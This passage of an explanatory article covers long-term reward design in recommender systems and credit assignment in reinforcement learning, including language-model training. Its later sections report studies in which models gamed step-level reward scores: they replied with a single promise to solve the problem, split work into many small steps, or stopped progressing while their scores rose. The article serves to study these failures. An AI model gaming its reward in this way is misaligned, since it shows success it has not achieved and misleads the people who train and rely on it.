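Show A scores 0.10 × (1 + 1) = 0.20 and show B scores 0.06 × (1 + 4) = 0.30, so B ranks first without anyone setting a weight.

Spotify already had a model for the chance of a play. To predict return days, Spotify uses only complete 60-day records, as the control version in that test did. The records come from people who found the show anywhere in the app. For each show, Spotify fits a regression that relates return days to a numerical summary of the listener's tastes. In this method's first live test, the regression for a typical show was based on about 7,000 past discoveries.

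Pooling these records requires a form of surrogacy. Once someone has played a show, whether they found it through a banner or a search must not matter for their later listening. People who search for a show probably want it more, which could violate this assumption, but in the live test the predictions matched the actual number of return days almost perfectly.

That test covered banners in 12 countries over one week, with one recommendation per user and 60 days of follow-up. The control group saw the show they were most likely to play. Among the 63 percent of users for whom the choice of method could make a difference, the new score led to fewer first plays, but users spent 32 percent more days and 81 percent more minutes with the recommended show. The median user's minutes also rose by more than 80 percent, so a few devoted fans do not explain the result.

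These figures cover only the recommended show. If listeners to show B merely give up another podcast, the score shows a false gain, because it is calculated as if recommending one show didn't affect listening to others. To account for this, a second test changed a whole shelf of recommendations for nine weeks. Over the first six weeks, listening to newly discovered podcasts rose by 6.2 percent, and 5.4 percent more users found a show that they played on at least three days and for two hours in total. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7 percent higher than with the old ranking, so new podcasts did not simply replace old ones, although podcasts could still have replaced music. The benefit took many weeks to appear in full, so an early measurement would have understated it.

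Estimating a recommendation's value from all of a user's podcast listening gave a standard error more than 350 times as large as Spotify's method did, so matching the method's precision that way would take over 120,000 times as much data. This saving depends on the assumption about habits. On a news site, where people read each article once, counting returns to the same item would be useless.

### The value of leaving the page at YouTube

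YouTube counts later value across the whole platform, so it has to consider what users would have done anyway. A person who leaves a page of recommendations without clicking may return an hour later through a search. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, therefore credit a video only with its lift:

lift = expected later reward after clicking the video − expected later reward after leaving the page

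The reward is a measure of users' satisfaction with what they watch. The model assumes that people look down the list one video at a time, and at each one either click, leave or move on. Wu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the best order ranks videos by

score = [P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave))] × lift

The audio app can use the same formula, with active days as the reward. Suppose a user who leaves the page will be active on 20 of the next 60 days anyway, compared with 20.4 after playing A and 21.5 after playing B. B's lift is only 1.5 days, although its players return to it on four days, because they would have opened the app on most of those days for something else. Suppose also that 10 percent of users leave when they reach A and 14 percent leave when they reach B. The scores are

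- A: 0.10/0.20 × 0.4 = 0.20
- B: 0.06/0.20 × 1.5 = 0.45

B comes first again, and computing the expected lift from each order directly confirms this. With A on top, the lift is 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.06 × 1.5 = 0.112 days, where 0.80 is the share of users who move on to B. With B on top, it is 0.122 days.

If the app left out what happens after people leave, it would credit each show with all later activity. A would score 0.5 × 20.4 = 10.2 and B would score 0.3 × 21.5 = 6.45. The 20 days that would have happened anyway are so much larger than the difference between the shows that the ranking again favours whatever people click.

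YouTube trains the model continuously on user histories from the past few days. The model first learns the later reward from people who left without clicking, then how much more reward followed a click on each video (the lift). YouTube also explores by occasionally moving a random video to the top. The first version, which multiplied the lift by the ordinary click rate, raised YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21 percent over the previous hand-built formula (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). Replacing the click rate with the fraction above added another 0.66 percent (0.60 to 0.72).

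The most informative test set the value of leaving the page to zero. Satisfaction from recommendations on the page rose by 0.2 percent, so a team responsible only for that page would have considered the change a success, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 percent.

The lift may still be too high for some videos, because people in the mood to watch are more likely both to click and to keep watching afterwards, and moving videos at random does not randomise who clicks. A model trained on a few days of history also learns about satisfaction over days, not months.

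### Reinforcement learning over whole sessions

A sequence of recommendations can have effects that no single item has, such as boredom after ten similar videos. Reinforcement learning can take this into account because it values each choice by everything that follows. An early system for shopping feeds, which Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) describe in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, used the reward

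reward = ω₁ × clicks + ω₂ × items scrolled past + ω₃ × β / time until the next visit

The ω terms are weights and β is a scaling constant. The last term grows as users return sooner. Zou and colleagues tested the system on synthetic data and on records from a real shopping platform.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou later used return time in live operation. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, start from existing predictions of eight reactions, including watch time, likes and comments. Each time a user requests more videos, the policy chooses eight weights, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. Training aims to minimise

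T₁ + γ × T₂ + γ² × T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of the first session and the start of the next, and so on. The discount γ is 0.95 and applies only between sessions. If it applied to every request, a return time would lose over 90 percent of its weight fifty requests earlier, and the policy would hardly learn from it.

In the audio app, such a policy would choose the weight on follows. If users come back after 19 hours on average when the weight is 4, and after 20 hours when it is 2, training moves the weight towards 4 and show B rises to the top. The policy can also learn different weights for different users, and nobody has to decide how much a follow is worth.

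Return times are very noisy, so Cai and colleagues divide each one by a prediction for that user and session. A user predicted to return after 10 hours who takes 15 scores 1.5, and one predicted to return after 48 hours who takes 36 scores 0.75. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users would otherwise dominate. Even so, one standard reinforcement learning method was too unstable to include in the live test.

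The live test compared the policy with an automatic search for good weights. The difference took about 100 days to develop fully. By then, users were opening the app 0.45 percent more often and there were 0.2 percent more daily users. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.053 percent, which is small but statistically significant at Kuaishou's scale. The policy also earned rewards for watch time, likes and other immediate reactions, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from the return-time reward.

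### Learning the item score from the long-run goal

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*DCEO*, 2026) criticise all these designs because someone has to construct the target, either by choosing a behaviour that predicts retention or by setting a rule for dividing later value among items. They work on product search at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where the goal is to increase a user's total spending over several days. Hand-set weights are usually the same for everyone, and each adjustment requires another slow A/B test. A more fundamental problem, seen earlier with clicks and retention, is that a score can predict spending well even if ranking items to raise that score doesn't increase spending.

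DCEO therefore learns the item score from the effect it seems to have on the goal. It trains two main models together:

1. One model looks at the user and the search and sets weights on 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a purchase above a certain price. The weighted sum is the product's score.
2. The system averages these scores over everything the user saw that day and adjusts the average to what it would have been for 100 products. Without this adjustment, the measure would also depend on how long people browsed.
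3. The other model predicts the user's spending over four days from this average and from facts about the user.
4. Training changes the weights so as to increase the predicted gain in spending if the average score were 5 percent higher.

The measure of success is

relative effect = (predicted spending with the score 5% higher − predicted spending now) / predicted spending now

Only the first model runs in live search, where its score is added to the existing ranking formula.

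In the audio app, suppose DCEO puts a weight of 0.1 on the chance of a play and 0.9 on the chance of a follow. Show A then scores 0.0145 and show B scores 0.0222. The new score is only one part of the ranking formula, so B would rank first only if the app gave the score enough influence.

Weights chosen only to predict high spending had a relative effect of 2.2 percent. Training on the estimated causal effect raised this to 3.1 percent, and adding a second training signal raised it to 5.3 percent. The second signal rewards scores that rank users in the same order as their spending, after adjusting for what is normal for each kind of user. Alone, it achieved 4.8 percent, more than the causal signal. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better measure of association, which weakens the case that optimising the causal effect is what matters. The evaluation also relied on the same prediction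 model, which learned from ordinary records in which hidden causes could affect both scores and spending.

The live test does not depend on that model. Over 41 days, the learned score raised spending and clicks by 0.36 percent each and purchases by 0.12 percent, compared with a conventional score that multiplies the chance of a click, the chance of a purchase after a click and the expected price. The test does not show that the learned score would beat the rewards used at Pinterest or Spotify.

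DCEO also leaves more to human choice than its criticism of other designs suggests. Someone still has to choose the goal, and the weights depend heavily on it. When the goal was clicks over four days, the model put 99.9 percent of the weight on the chance of an immediate click, compared with 40 percent when the goal was spending. A four-day total is also closer to the early signals used in this field than to the long-run outcomes those signals are meant to predict.

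### Retention as a surrogate

Most of these tests measured how much people used or spent on a platform. People tend to return to things they like, and platforms often treat a return visit as a sign of satisfaction. But someone trying to watch fewer short videos may also open the app sooner than they intended, and Kuaishou's reward would count that as a success. A shopper may come back because the first purchase was wrong. Alibaba's four-day total would count both purchases as gains if both fell within that period, which would often end before the buyer knew whether the product was any good.

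YouTube's satisfaction measure comes closer to capturing whether people valued what they watched. But a person can be satisfied with each video and still regret spending the evening watching. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) therefore proposes checking platforms with external surveys on whether users regret their time there or feel a loss of self-control. The audio app could be checked by asking listeners of both shows, two months later, whether they were glad they had spent time listening. If B's listeners return four times as often but are no happier about the time they spent, the app has increased activity without benefiting them.

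## Dividing a late reward among earlier actions

Spotify credits a recommendation only with later listening to the same show, so it never has to divide one outcome among many choices. Most long tasks don't allow this. An AI shopping assistant may send a dozen messages before a shopper buys a laptop, and the store later learns only whether the shopper kept it. Whether they kept it may have depended only on one message, which asked about software.

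*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961. Feedback in such tasks often gives little information about causes, so a learning system can mistake luck for skill. If a careless answer happens to come before a purchase that the customer is happy with, training may make careless answers more common.

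### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning divides a task into steps. At each step the system is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. One complete run, such as a conversation and its result, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. The value function gives the expected return from each state if the system keeps acting as it does now. A system with these values can evaluate an action immediately by whether it led to a better state than expected.

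There are two classical ways to learn the values. Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends, then moves the estimate for each visited state towards the return that followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [G − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate for state s, G is the return and α is the step size. The return equals the true value on average, so the method has no systematic error. But G also reflects every chance event later in the episode, which makes it noisy.

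Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. After each step, it moves the estimate for the old state towards the reward r plus the estimate for the new state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) described methods of this kind as the most widely used in the field.

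In a simple example, a system always moves through ten states in the same order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the tenth, so the true value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0, and the step size is 0.1.

Monte Carlo learning raises all ten estimates to 0.1 at the end of the first episode. Temporal-difference learning raises only the tenth state's estimate, because every other state led to a reward of 0 and a state with an estimate of 0. In the second episode, it raises the ninth state's estimate to a tenth of 0.1, or 0.01. With this method, the first state's estimate doesn't change until the tenth episode, when it rises to 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. The first state's estimate passes 0.5 in the seventh episode with Monte Carlo learning and in the 97th with temporal-difference learning.

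The example favours Monte Carlo learning because nothing in it is random. Suppose each step also brings a random reward with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The return from the first state would have a standard deviation of about 3.2, more than three times the value being learned. Temporal-difference learning adds only one new random reward to each update, since the estimate for the next state already averages over earlier episodes.

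A system can also remedy this slowness by storing its episodes and reusing them until all the estimates are consistent. In the original example, this gives the correct value of 1 after a single episode.

### Later states as surrogates

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, compare Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning on stored data. In their main example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Some visitors click through to a checkout page, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo learning estimates each version's value from its own sales. Temporal-difference learning multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate among checkout visitors from all versions.

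Suppose each version gets 10,000 visitors, 5 percent of them click, and 4 percent of those who click buy. Each version makes only about 20 sales, so the typical error of the Monte Carlo estimate is 22 percent of the true sales rate. Temporal-difference learning combines the version's 500 clicks with the 2,000 sales from all versions, which reduces the typical error to 5 percent.

Suppose one version promises free delivery that doesn't exist. It gets clicks from 10 percent of visitors, but only 1 percent of those who click buy. Its true sales rate is 0.1 percent, half that of the other versions. Temporal-difference learning applies the shared checkout rate of about 4 percent and estimates 0.4 percent, which makes the misleading page look like the best one. The method uses the click as a surrogate for the sale, which fails here because visitors who click on this version are less likely to buy.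 Cheikhi and Russo also connect temporal-difference learning to surrogates, citing both Prentice and the surrogate index.

They also prove how much the method gains when its assumption holds. With large datasets, the squared error of temporal-difference learning, divided by that of Monte Carlo learning, equals a weighted average, across later states, of the share of visits that came through the state being evaluated. The smaller the share, the more a state's estimate can draw on data from other episodes. In the shop example, the ratio is about 0.05. If no two versions led to the same later state, it would be 1, and the two methods would give identical estimates.

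The gain can be even larger for the difference in value between two actions, which is used to choose between them. If both actions lead to the same later state, any error in that state's estimate affects both equally and cancels. In simulated chains of 120 steps, the squared error of temporal-difference learning was about 5 times smaller for the value of a single state and up to 100 times smaller for the difference between two states.

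### Value functions and surrogate indexes

A value function and a surrogate index both predict a later result from what has happened so far. Both also reduce noise by leaving out chance events that happen later. Yang and colleagues found this with their index at the *Boston Globe*.

| | Surrogate index | Value function |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Long-run outcome | Return |
| Information used | Surrogates and background facts | Current state |
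| Source of data | Past records of other people | The system's own earlier episodes |
| What must be complete | The surrogates must capture the treatment's whole effect | The state must contain everything that matters for what follows |
| What must stay the same | The link between surrogates and outcome | The policy and its surroundings |

Temporal-difference learning in effect applies a surrogate index at every step, using the next state as the surrogate. The self-referential rule that the Netflix researchers used for ongoing treatments has the same form.

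The shop could avoid being misled by the page if it added the page version to the description of the checkout state. But the versions would then share no later state, so the method would lose its advantage over Monte Carlo learning. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how a system should learn which details of the past to discard.

The last row of the table shows another form of the comparability problem. Suppose the shopping assistant can ask which program a shopper wants to run, but its current policy ignores the answer. Sixty percent of shoppers keep their laptops whether or not they have named a program, so the value function assigns 0.6 to both states and asking appears to have no value. After training teaches the assistant to check the program's requirements, 85 percent of shoppers who name a program keep their laptops, so the estimate of 0.6 for that state is out of date.

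A surrogate index becomes outdated when the world changes. A value function also becomes outdated when training improves the policy, because it predicts returns under the old policy. Reinforcement learning therefore alternates between adjusting the value function to predict returns under the current policy and improving the policy according to the current value function, as Sutton and Barto describe.

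Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, avoids part of this problem by estimating the value of acting as well as possible from now on, whatever policy collected the data. It does this using the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. If the estimates are noisy, the highest one is probably too high. In Sutton and Barto's example, one choice ends the episode with a reward of 0, while the other leads to many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. Q-learning at first selects the second choice far more often, because one of its many actions usually looks good by luck. The same kind of error exaggerates the measured gains of winning versions in A/B tests, and the remedy is similar. One set of data is used to select the best action and another to estimate its value.

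### Fading credit and discounting

Eligibility traces combine temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning. Each visited state gets a trace of 1, which is multiplied by a factor λ at every later step. When a temporal-difference error occurs, the system updates every visited state in proportion to its remaining trace. With λ = 0 this is ordinary temporal-difference learning, and with λ = 1 it closely resembles Monte Carlo learning. *Eligibility Traces*, a set of lecture slides, describes the trace as a short-term, fading memory.

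In the chain of ten states with λ = 0.9, the first state's trace has shrunk to 0.9⁹, or 0.39, when the reward arrives, so the state's estimate rises to 0.039 in the first episode. But after 1,000 steps the trace would be almost zero. Traces also assign credit by recency alone, so a goodbye at the end of the conversation gets more credit for the sale than the question about software near the beginning.

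A discount factor changes the system's goal, though it can look like a way of assigning credit. It multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/23,000 of the weight of an immediate reward. Cheikhi and Russo explain discounting as a constant chance that the episode ends. At 0.99, that chance is 1 percent per step, so the system acts as if episodes lasted 100 steps on average. If a careless answer loses the store a customer 1,000 steps later, the loss has almost no effect on what the system learns, however well it assigns credit. For this reason, Kuaishou's researchers discounted only between sessions.

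### Rewarding each change in the prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, do without discounting and move the late reward to the steps that earned it. A network learns from complete episodes to predict the return. Each step then receives the change in the prediction as its reward:

reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

At the end, a correction makes up the difference between the last prediction and the actual return.

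Their example is a workshop that repairs pocket watches and sells them. It knows the sale price but not the costs of repair and delivery, and it must decide whether repairing a certain brand pays. Delivery costs depend partly on the brand, which may need special packing, and partly on unrelated things such as the weather. Suppose one job ends in a loss of $17:

| Step | Predicted profit afterwards | Reward for the step |
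|---|---|---|
| The workshop accepts the watch | $2 | +$2 |
| The repair costs the usual amount | $2 | $0 |
| A storm delays the delivery | −$18 | −$20 |
| The job ends with a loss of $17 | | +$1 (correction) |

The rewards add up to −$17, the actual result. Monte Carlo learning would assign the whole loss to the decision to accept the watch, and would need many jobs to average out the effect of the weather. RUDDER assigns that decision $2, its expected profit, because the network has learned from past deliveries that storms cost about $20.

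Since the rewards in each episode add up to the original return, every policy keeps the same expected return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore prove that the best policy stays the same, even if the network's predictions are poor. Accurate predictions matter for speed. A redistribution is optimal if, after every step, the rewards still to come have an expected sum of zero. This holds when the expected reward for each step is

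q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

where q is the expected original return after taking action a in state s. The first step has no predecessor, so it receives its whole q. In the workshop, if a fifth of deliveries meet a storm, each delivery in good weather earns +$5, and the rewards for weather average zero. No reward is then delayed, on average, and the system can compare the actions in a state by averaging their immediate rewards.

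The network could still assign credit to the wrong step. If a game character needs a key to open a door, the final state shows whether the character has the key. The network could predict the return from that state without using the step when the character picked up the key. RUDDER therefore uses the changes since the previous step as the network's input. The key then appears in the input only when the character picks it up, and the network has to store that information for later steps.

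The researchers had first tried to train the same kind of network to serve as an ordinary value function, and failed. RUDDER later solved a test task while the network's predictions were still too inaccurate for that use. It relies on the difference between consecutive predictions, which cancels the errors they tend to share.

In one of their tests, only the first action affects the expected return, and random later events add noise. The table gives the average number of episodes that each method needed to learn the right first action:

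| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with eligibility traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

The researchers designed this task to expose the weaknesses of the older methods. Results on 52 Atari games were more mixed. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm raised the final score in 29 games, while the standard algorithm alone did at least as well in the other 23. That split could easily be due to chance. The gains were large in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. In Bowling, for example, the average final score rose from 56 to 192, as RUDDER rewarded the actions that steered the ball. In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068 because the network produced spurious rewards. Training RUDDER's network also takes extra time, which may not be worthwhile when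 rewards arrive promptly.

### Asking which action made the outcome likelier

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the usual prediction. A value function predicts the outcome from the action, while their method looks back from the outcome and estimates which action probably came before it. The credit depends on a ratio:

h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(y | x, a) / P(y | x)

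Here π is the policy's probability of taking action a in state x, and h is the probability that it took a, given that y followed. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also the factor by which taking a changes the probability of y.

Suppose the shopping assistant asks about software in 20 percent of conversations, and 60 percent of all shoppers keep their laptops. Among conversations with shoppers who kept them, 24 percent included the question. The ratio is 24/20, or 1.2, so 1.2 × 60 = 72 percent of shoppers who got the question kept their laptops. If the assistant opens half of all conversations and half of the successful ones with "Hello", the ratio is 1 and the greeting gets no credit.

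The method multiplies each later reward by the ratio for the state in which it arrived. When it compares an action with the policy's average, rewards with a ratio of 1 drop out, along with their noise. One episode can also update the estimates for actions that the system didn't take. Hidden causes are less of a problem here than with users' clicks or searches, because the policy picks the action at random, with known probabilities in each state.

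In one of the researchers' tests, an initial choice leads, several steps later, to a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1. The states in between look identical whichever choice the system made. Temporal-difference learning could not learn the right choice, because its estimates for the identical states averaged the good and bad endings. Monte Carlo learning learned it, but performed worse when the researchers added random rewards along the way. The hindsight method performed best with this noise.

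That version of the method makes the surrogacy assumption, that the later state contains everything relevant to its reward. When the researchers hid the state that determined the reward in another test, this version stopped helping. A second version, which uses the total return in place of a later state, still worked in that test, but it did no better than Monte Carlo learning in the test with random rewards.

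All these tests were small, and the probabilities are harder to estimate in large problems. The version based on returns divides by h, so if h is really 0.1 and the system estimates 0.01, the ratio comes out ten times too large. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses the practical difficulty of estimating such ratios when neural networks represent the policy.

### Synthetic returns

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, learn which earlier states predict a later reward and pay the system as soon as it reaches one of them. A network predicts the reward at each step from the current state and a memory of all earlier states in the episode:

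predicted reward at step t = b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

The term b is what the current state explains by itself, and c is the contribution of each earlier state. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and determines whether earlier states matter at this step. After training, c(s) estimates how much a state adds to some future reward, however distant. The researchers call this the synthetic return and use it in the system's reward:

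training reward = w₁ × c(sₜ) + w₂ × rₜ

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the synthetic return and the game's own reward r.

One test of synthetic returns used a game called Key-to-Door. The player has 15 steps to find a key, which earns nothing at the time, then spends 60 steps collecting apples worth 1 point each. At the end, a door gives 5 points, but only to a player with the key. A standard system learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key consistently. With synthetic returns, it learned both. The synthetic return rose sharply when the player took the key and stayed near zero for the apples, because the current state was already enough to predict their rewards.

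The method assumes that contributions add up and that earlier states matter for only one later reward. If two states predict the same reward equally well, nothing determines which one gets the credit.

### Keeping the goal or replacing it

RUDDER and synthetic returns both turn a late reward into frequent early ones, but only RUDDER guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Suppose 60 percent of all shoppers keep their laptops, compared with 70 percent of those who mention a budget, because careful shoppers are more likely to do both. If synthetic returns reward budget mentions, the assistant could collect more early reward by getting every shopper to state a budget, without changing what anyone buys.

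With redistribution, the assistant receives 0.6 at the start of a conversation and another 0.1 when the shopper mentions a budget. Because 60 percent of shoppers still keep their laptops, the correction at the end averages −0.1 and the total stays at 0.6, so prompting for a budget gains nothing overall. If the assistant is trained only on the learned rewards, there is no correction and the total is 0.7. The assistant then learns to ask everyone for a budget, which is metric gaming. The hindsight method would give the prompt a ratio of 1 and therefore no credit.

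A learned reward can still work well when it happens to match the goal. In the Atari game Skiing, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end. Raposo and colleagues got their best results there by setting w₂ to zero, which removed the game's own reward and left only synthetic returns. Their best run reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for the best earlier system, but results varied considerably between runs. Unlike a store still waiting for its outcomes, the researchers could check success against the final score.

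A method can preserve the best policy and still take a long time to find it. Potential-based reward shaping, an older method, also leaves the best policy unchanged. It rewards the system for each rise in a progress score but keeps the late reward in place, so the system still has to learn which earlier actions led to it. In a test with a 20-step delay, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes, while the best of nine shaping variants needed about 35,900.

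RUDDER's guarantee also depends on counting the correction in full. With a discount of 0.99 and a correction 1,000 steps later, the assistant would keep the 0.1 for prompting and lose almost nothing when the correction arrived. A system that judges actions only by their immediate redistributed rewards has the same weakness until the network relearns its predictions. Redistribution also cannot improve the reward it divides. If that reward is a star rating earned by a confident answer, the credit goes to that answer.

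Redistribution also doesn't shorten the wait for the outcome. The store can compute changes in the prediction during the conversation, but it can't compute the correction until it knows whether the shopper kept the laptop, so if it trains the assistant before then, it is training on a surrogate.

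## Assigning credit when training language models

Researchers tested most of the classical methods on games and small simulated tasks. The same problem arises on a much larger scale in training language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in training it often gets a single reward when the answer is finished. For a mathematics problem, the reward may be 1 if the final number is correct and 0 otherwise. An agent (a model that does a task by searching, clicking or running code) may get a reward of 1 if the task succeeded.

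### One reward for a whole attempt

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a laptop that runs a certain video-editing program. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the laptop meets the program's requirements.

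| Attempt | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the specifications, checks the graphics chip, buys a suitable laptop | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Opens the specifications, overlooks the chip, buys an unsuitable laptop | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Buys an unsuitable laptop straight from the search results | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Does the same as in attempt 3 | 0 | −0.58 |

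The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. (Some versions use the sample standard deviation, which gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.) Opening the specifications was a good step in attempt 2, but it gets the same −0.58 as overlooking the chip.

Other attempts can offset this. Opening the specifications also gets +1.73 in attempt 1, so its total is +1.15. But if attempt 1 had failed and attempt 3 had led to a suitable laptop by luck, opening the specifications would total −1.15 and buying straight from the search results would total +1.15. Like Monte Carlo learning, the method relies on many attempts to average out such luck.

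In longer tasks, more steps share a single reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. Answers to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000 tokens, but the model writes them in a single turn. Agents often take between 10 and 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set of software-engineering tasks, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes its only mistake at turn 3, every correct turn after it gets the same penalty as the mistake.

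Uniform credit can still be enough. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, after training on 90 tasks with outcome rewards alone. The training method collected more varied outcomes and limited how far the policy moved. Variety matters because when every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If an agent succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, a group of four has a 19 percent chance of containing at least one success, while a group of 32 has an 81 percent chance.

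Researchers have four main ways to assign finer credit. They can finish the task repeatedly from intermediate points, score each step, compare turns across attempts, or judge earlier steps in light of the result.

### Finishing the task many times from one point

VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, estimates the value of a partial answer by having the model write several endings and averaging their rewards. If 8 of 10 endings succeed when the model continues from just before a step, but only 3 of 10 succeed when it continues from just after, the step probably did harm, even if the original attempt succeeded. On two collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, VinePPO outperformed training with a learned value function.

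Generating the extra endings takes a lot of compute. When about half of them succeed, 200 endings from each of the two points still leave a standard error of 5 percentage points in the difference between their success rates.

A learned value function, or critic, avoids the need to finish a task many times, but may be a poor guide to single actions. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested a critic on simulated household and shopping tasks. At selected points in the tasks, they sampled several possible next actions and finished the task several times after each one. They then checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the results did. Its rankings were less accurate further from the end of the task, where they were close to guesses. Its predictions of the return also got worse with distance from the end, but even a critic with some skill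 at predicting returns could fail to tell which of two actions was better.

Their own method, SCALE, also trains the critic to predict the probability that the task will succeed. It credits each action with the change in that probability, plus later changes, which count less the later they occur. This is similar to how RUDDER rewards changes in a predicted return. SCALE reduces the credit when the predictions are unreliable. For example, if half of all tasks succeed, a constant prediction of 50 percent has an average squared error of 0.25. A critic that lowers the error to 0.20, without being too high or too low on average, gets a reliability weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Across five benchmarks, SCALE beat the compared methods in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

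### Scoring each step

A step-level reward model, usually called a process reward model, reads the task and the steps so far and scores the latest step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on human judgements of whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct, then studied how to turn its scores into credit.

The usual rule credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest score from that step onward, and give no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. The table applies both rules to an invented solution:

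| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| Announces a plan | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Makes a calculation error | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| States the wrong result | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum rewards restating and planning but penalises the attempt to calculate. In the experiments, models trained on the sum learned to produce preliminary thinking without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost immediately. Models trained with a smoothed version of the minimum rule performed about as well as those trained on final-answer checks, in 30 percent of the training steps. The best model, which also used answer checks for a small part of its training, averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

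### Step scores as surrogates

A step-level reward model is a surrogate, because its scores stand in for whether the task will succeed. Training with it therefore requires the assumptions described earlier. Once the scores are known, the chance of success must not depend on which policy wrote the steps (surrogacy), and a score must mean the same for the new policy's text as for the text used to build the model (comparability). Reinforcement learning makes both assumptions less likely to hold, because it favours any text that scores well, including kinds of text that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

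Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems using only step scores from a reward model. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4 percent. With another, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to reply to every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model did not mark this sentence down because it contains no mathematical error.

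Tiwari and colleagues tested what had raised the first score by rephrasing the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on problems held out from training fell from 0.64 to 0.47. It had been 0.25 before training, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing but did not reflect an ability to solve the problems either. The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the problems were very hard for it, so the experiment shows how far scores can rise without progress, but not how often this happens with stronger models.

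Counting steps creates further loopholes. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many small steps when the reward included the average step score. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one averages 75 percent, but dividing the correct part into nine steps raises the average to 90 percent. Under a different formula, models put the whole solution into one step to get a perfect score.

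Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) found the same problem on long tasks in a larger agent experiment, reported in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers and used another AI model to score every turn. They compared GRPO on outcomes alone with two versions that added step scores. One kept the weight on step scores fixed, and the other reduced it to zero between training updates 20 and 30 of 50.

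| Training | Overall outcome score | Score on the longest tasks | Attempts cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Step scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, step scores kept rising after update 30 while outcome scores fell. The agent inspected more images and called three times as many tools as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and it often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything. Its score for choosing trailer shots fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482, about the score for selecting every shot. A program computes that score by comparing the selection with the real trailer, so bias in an AI judge can't explain the drop.

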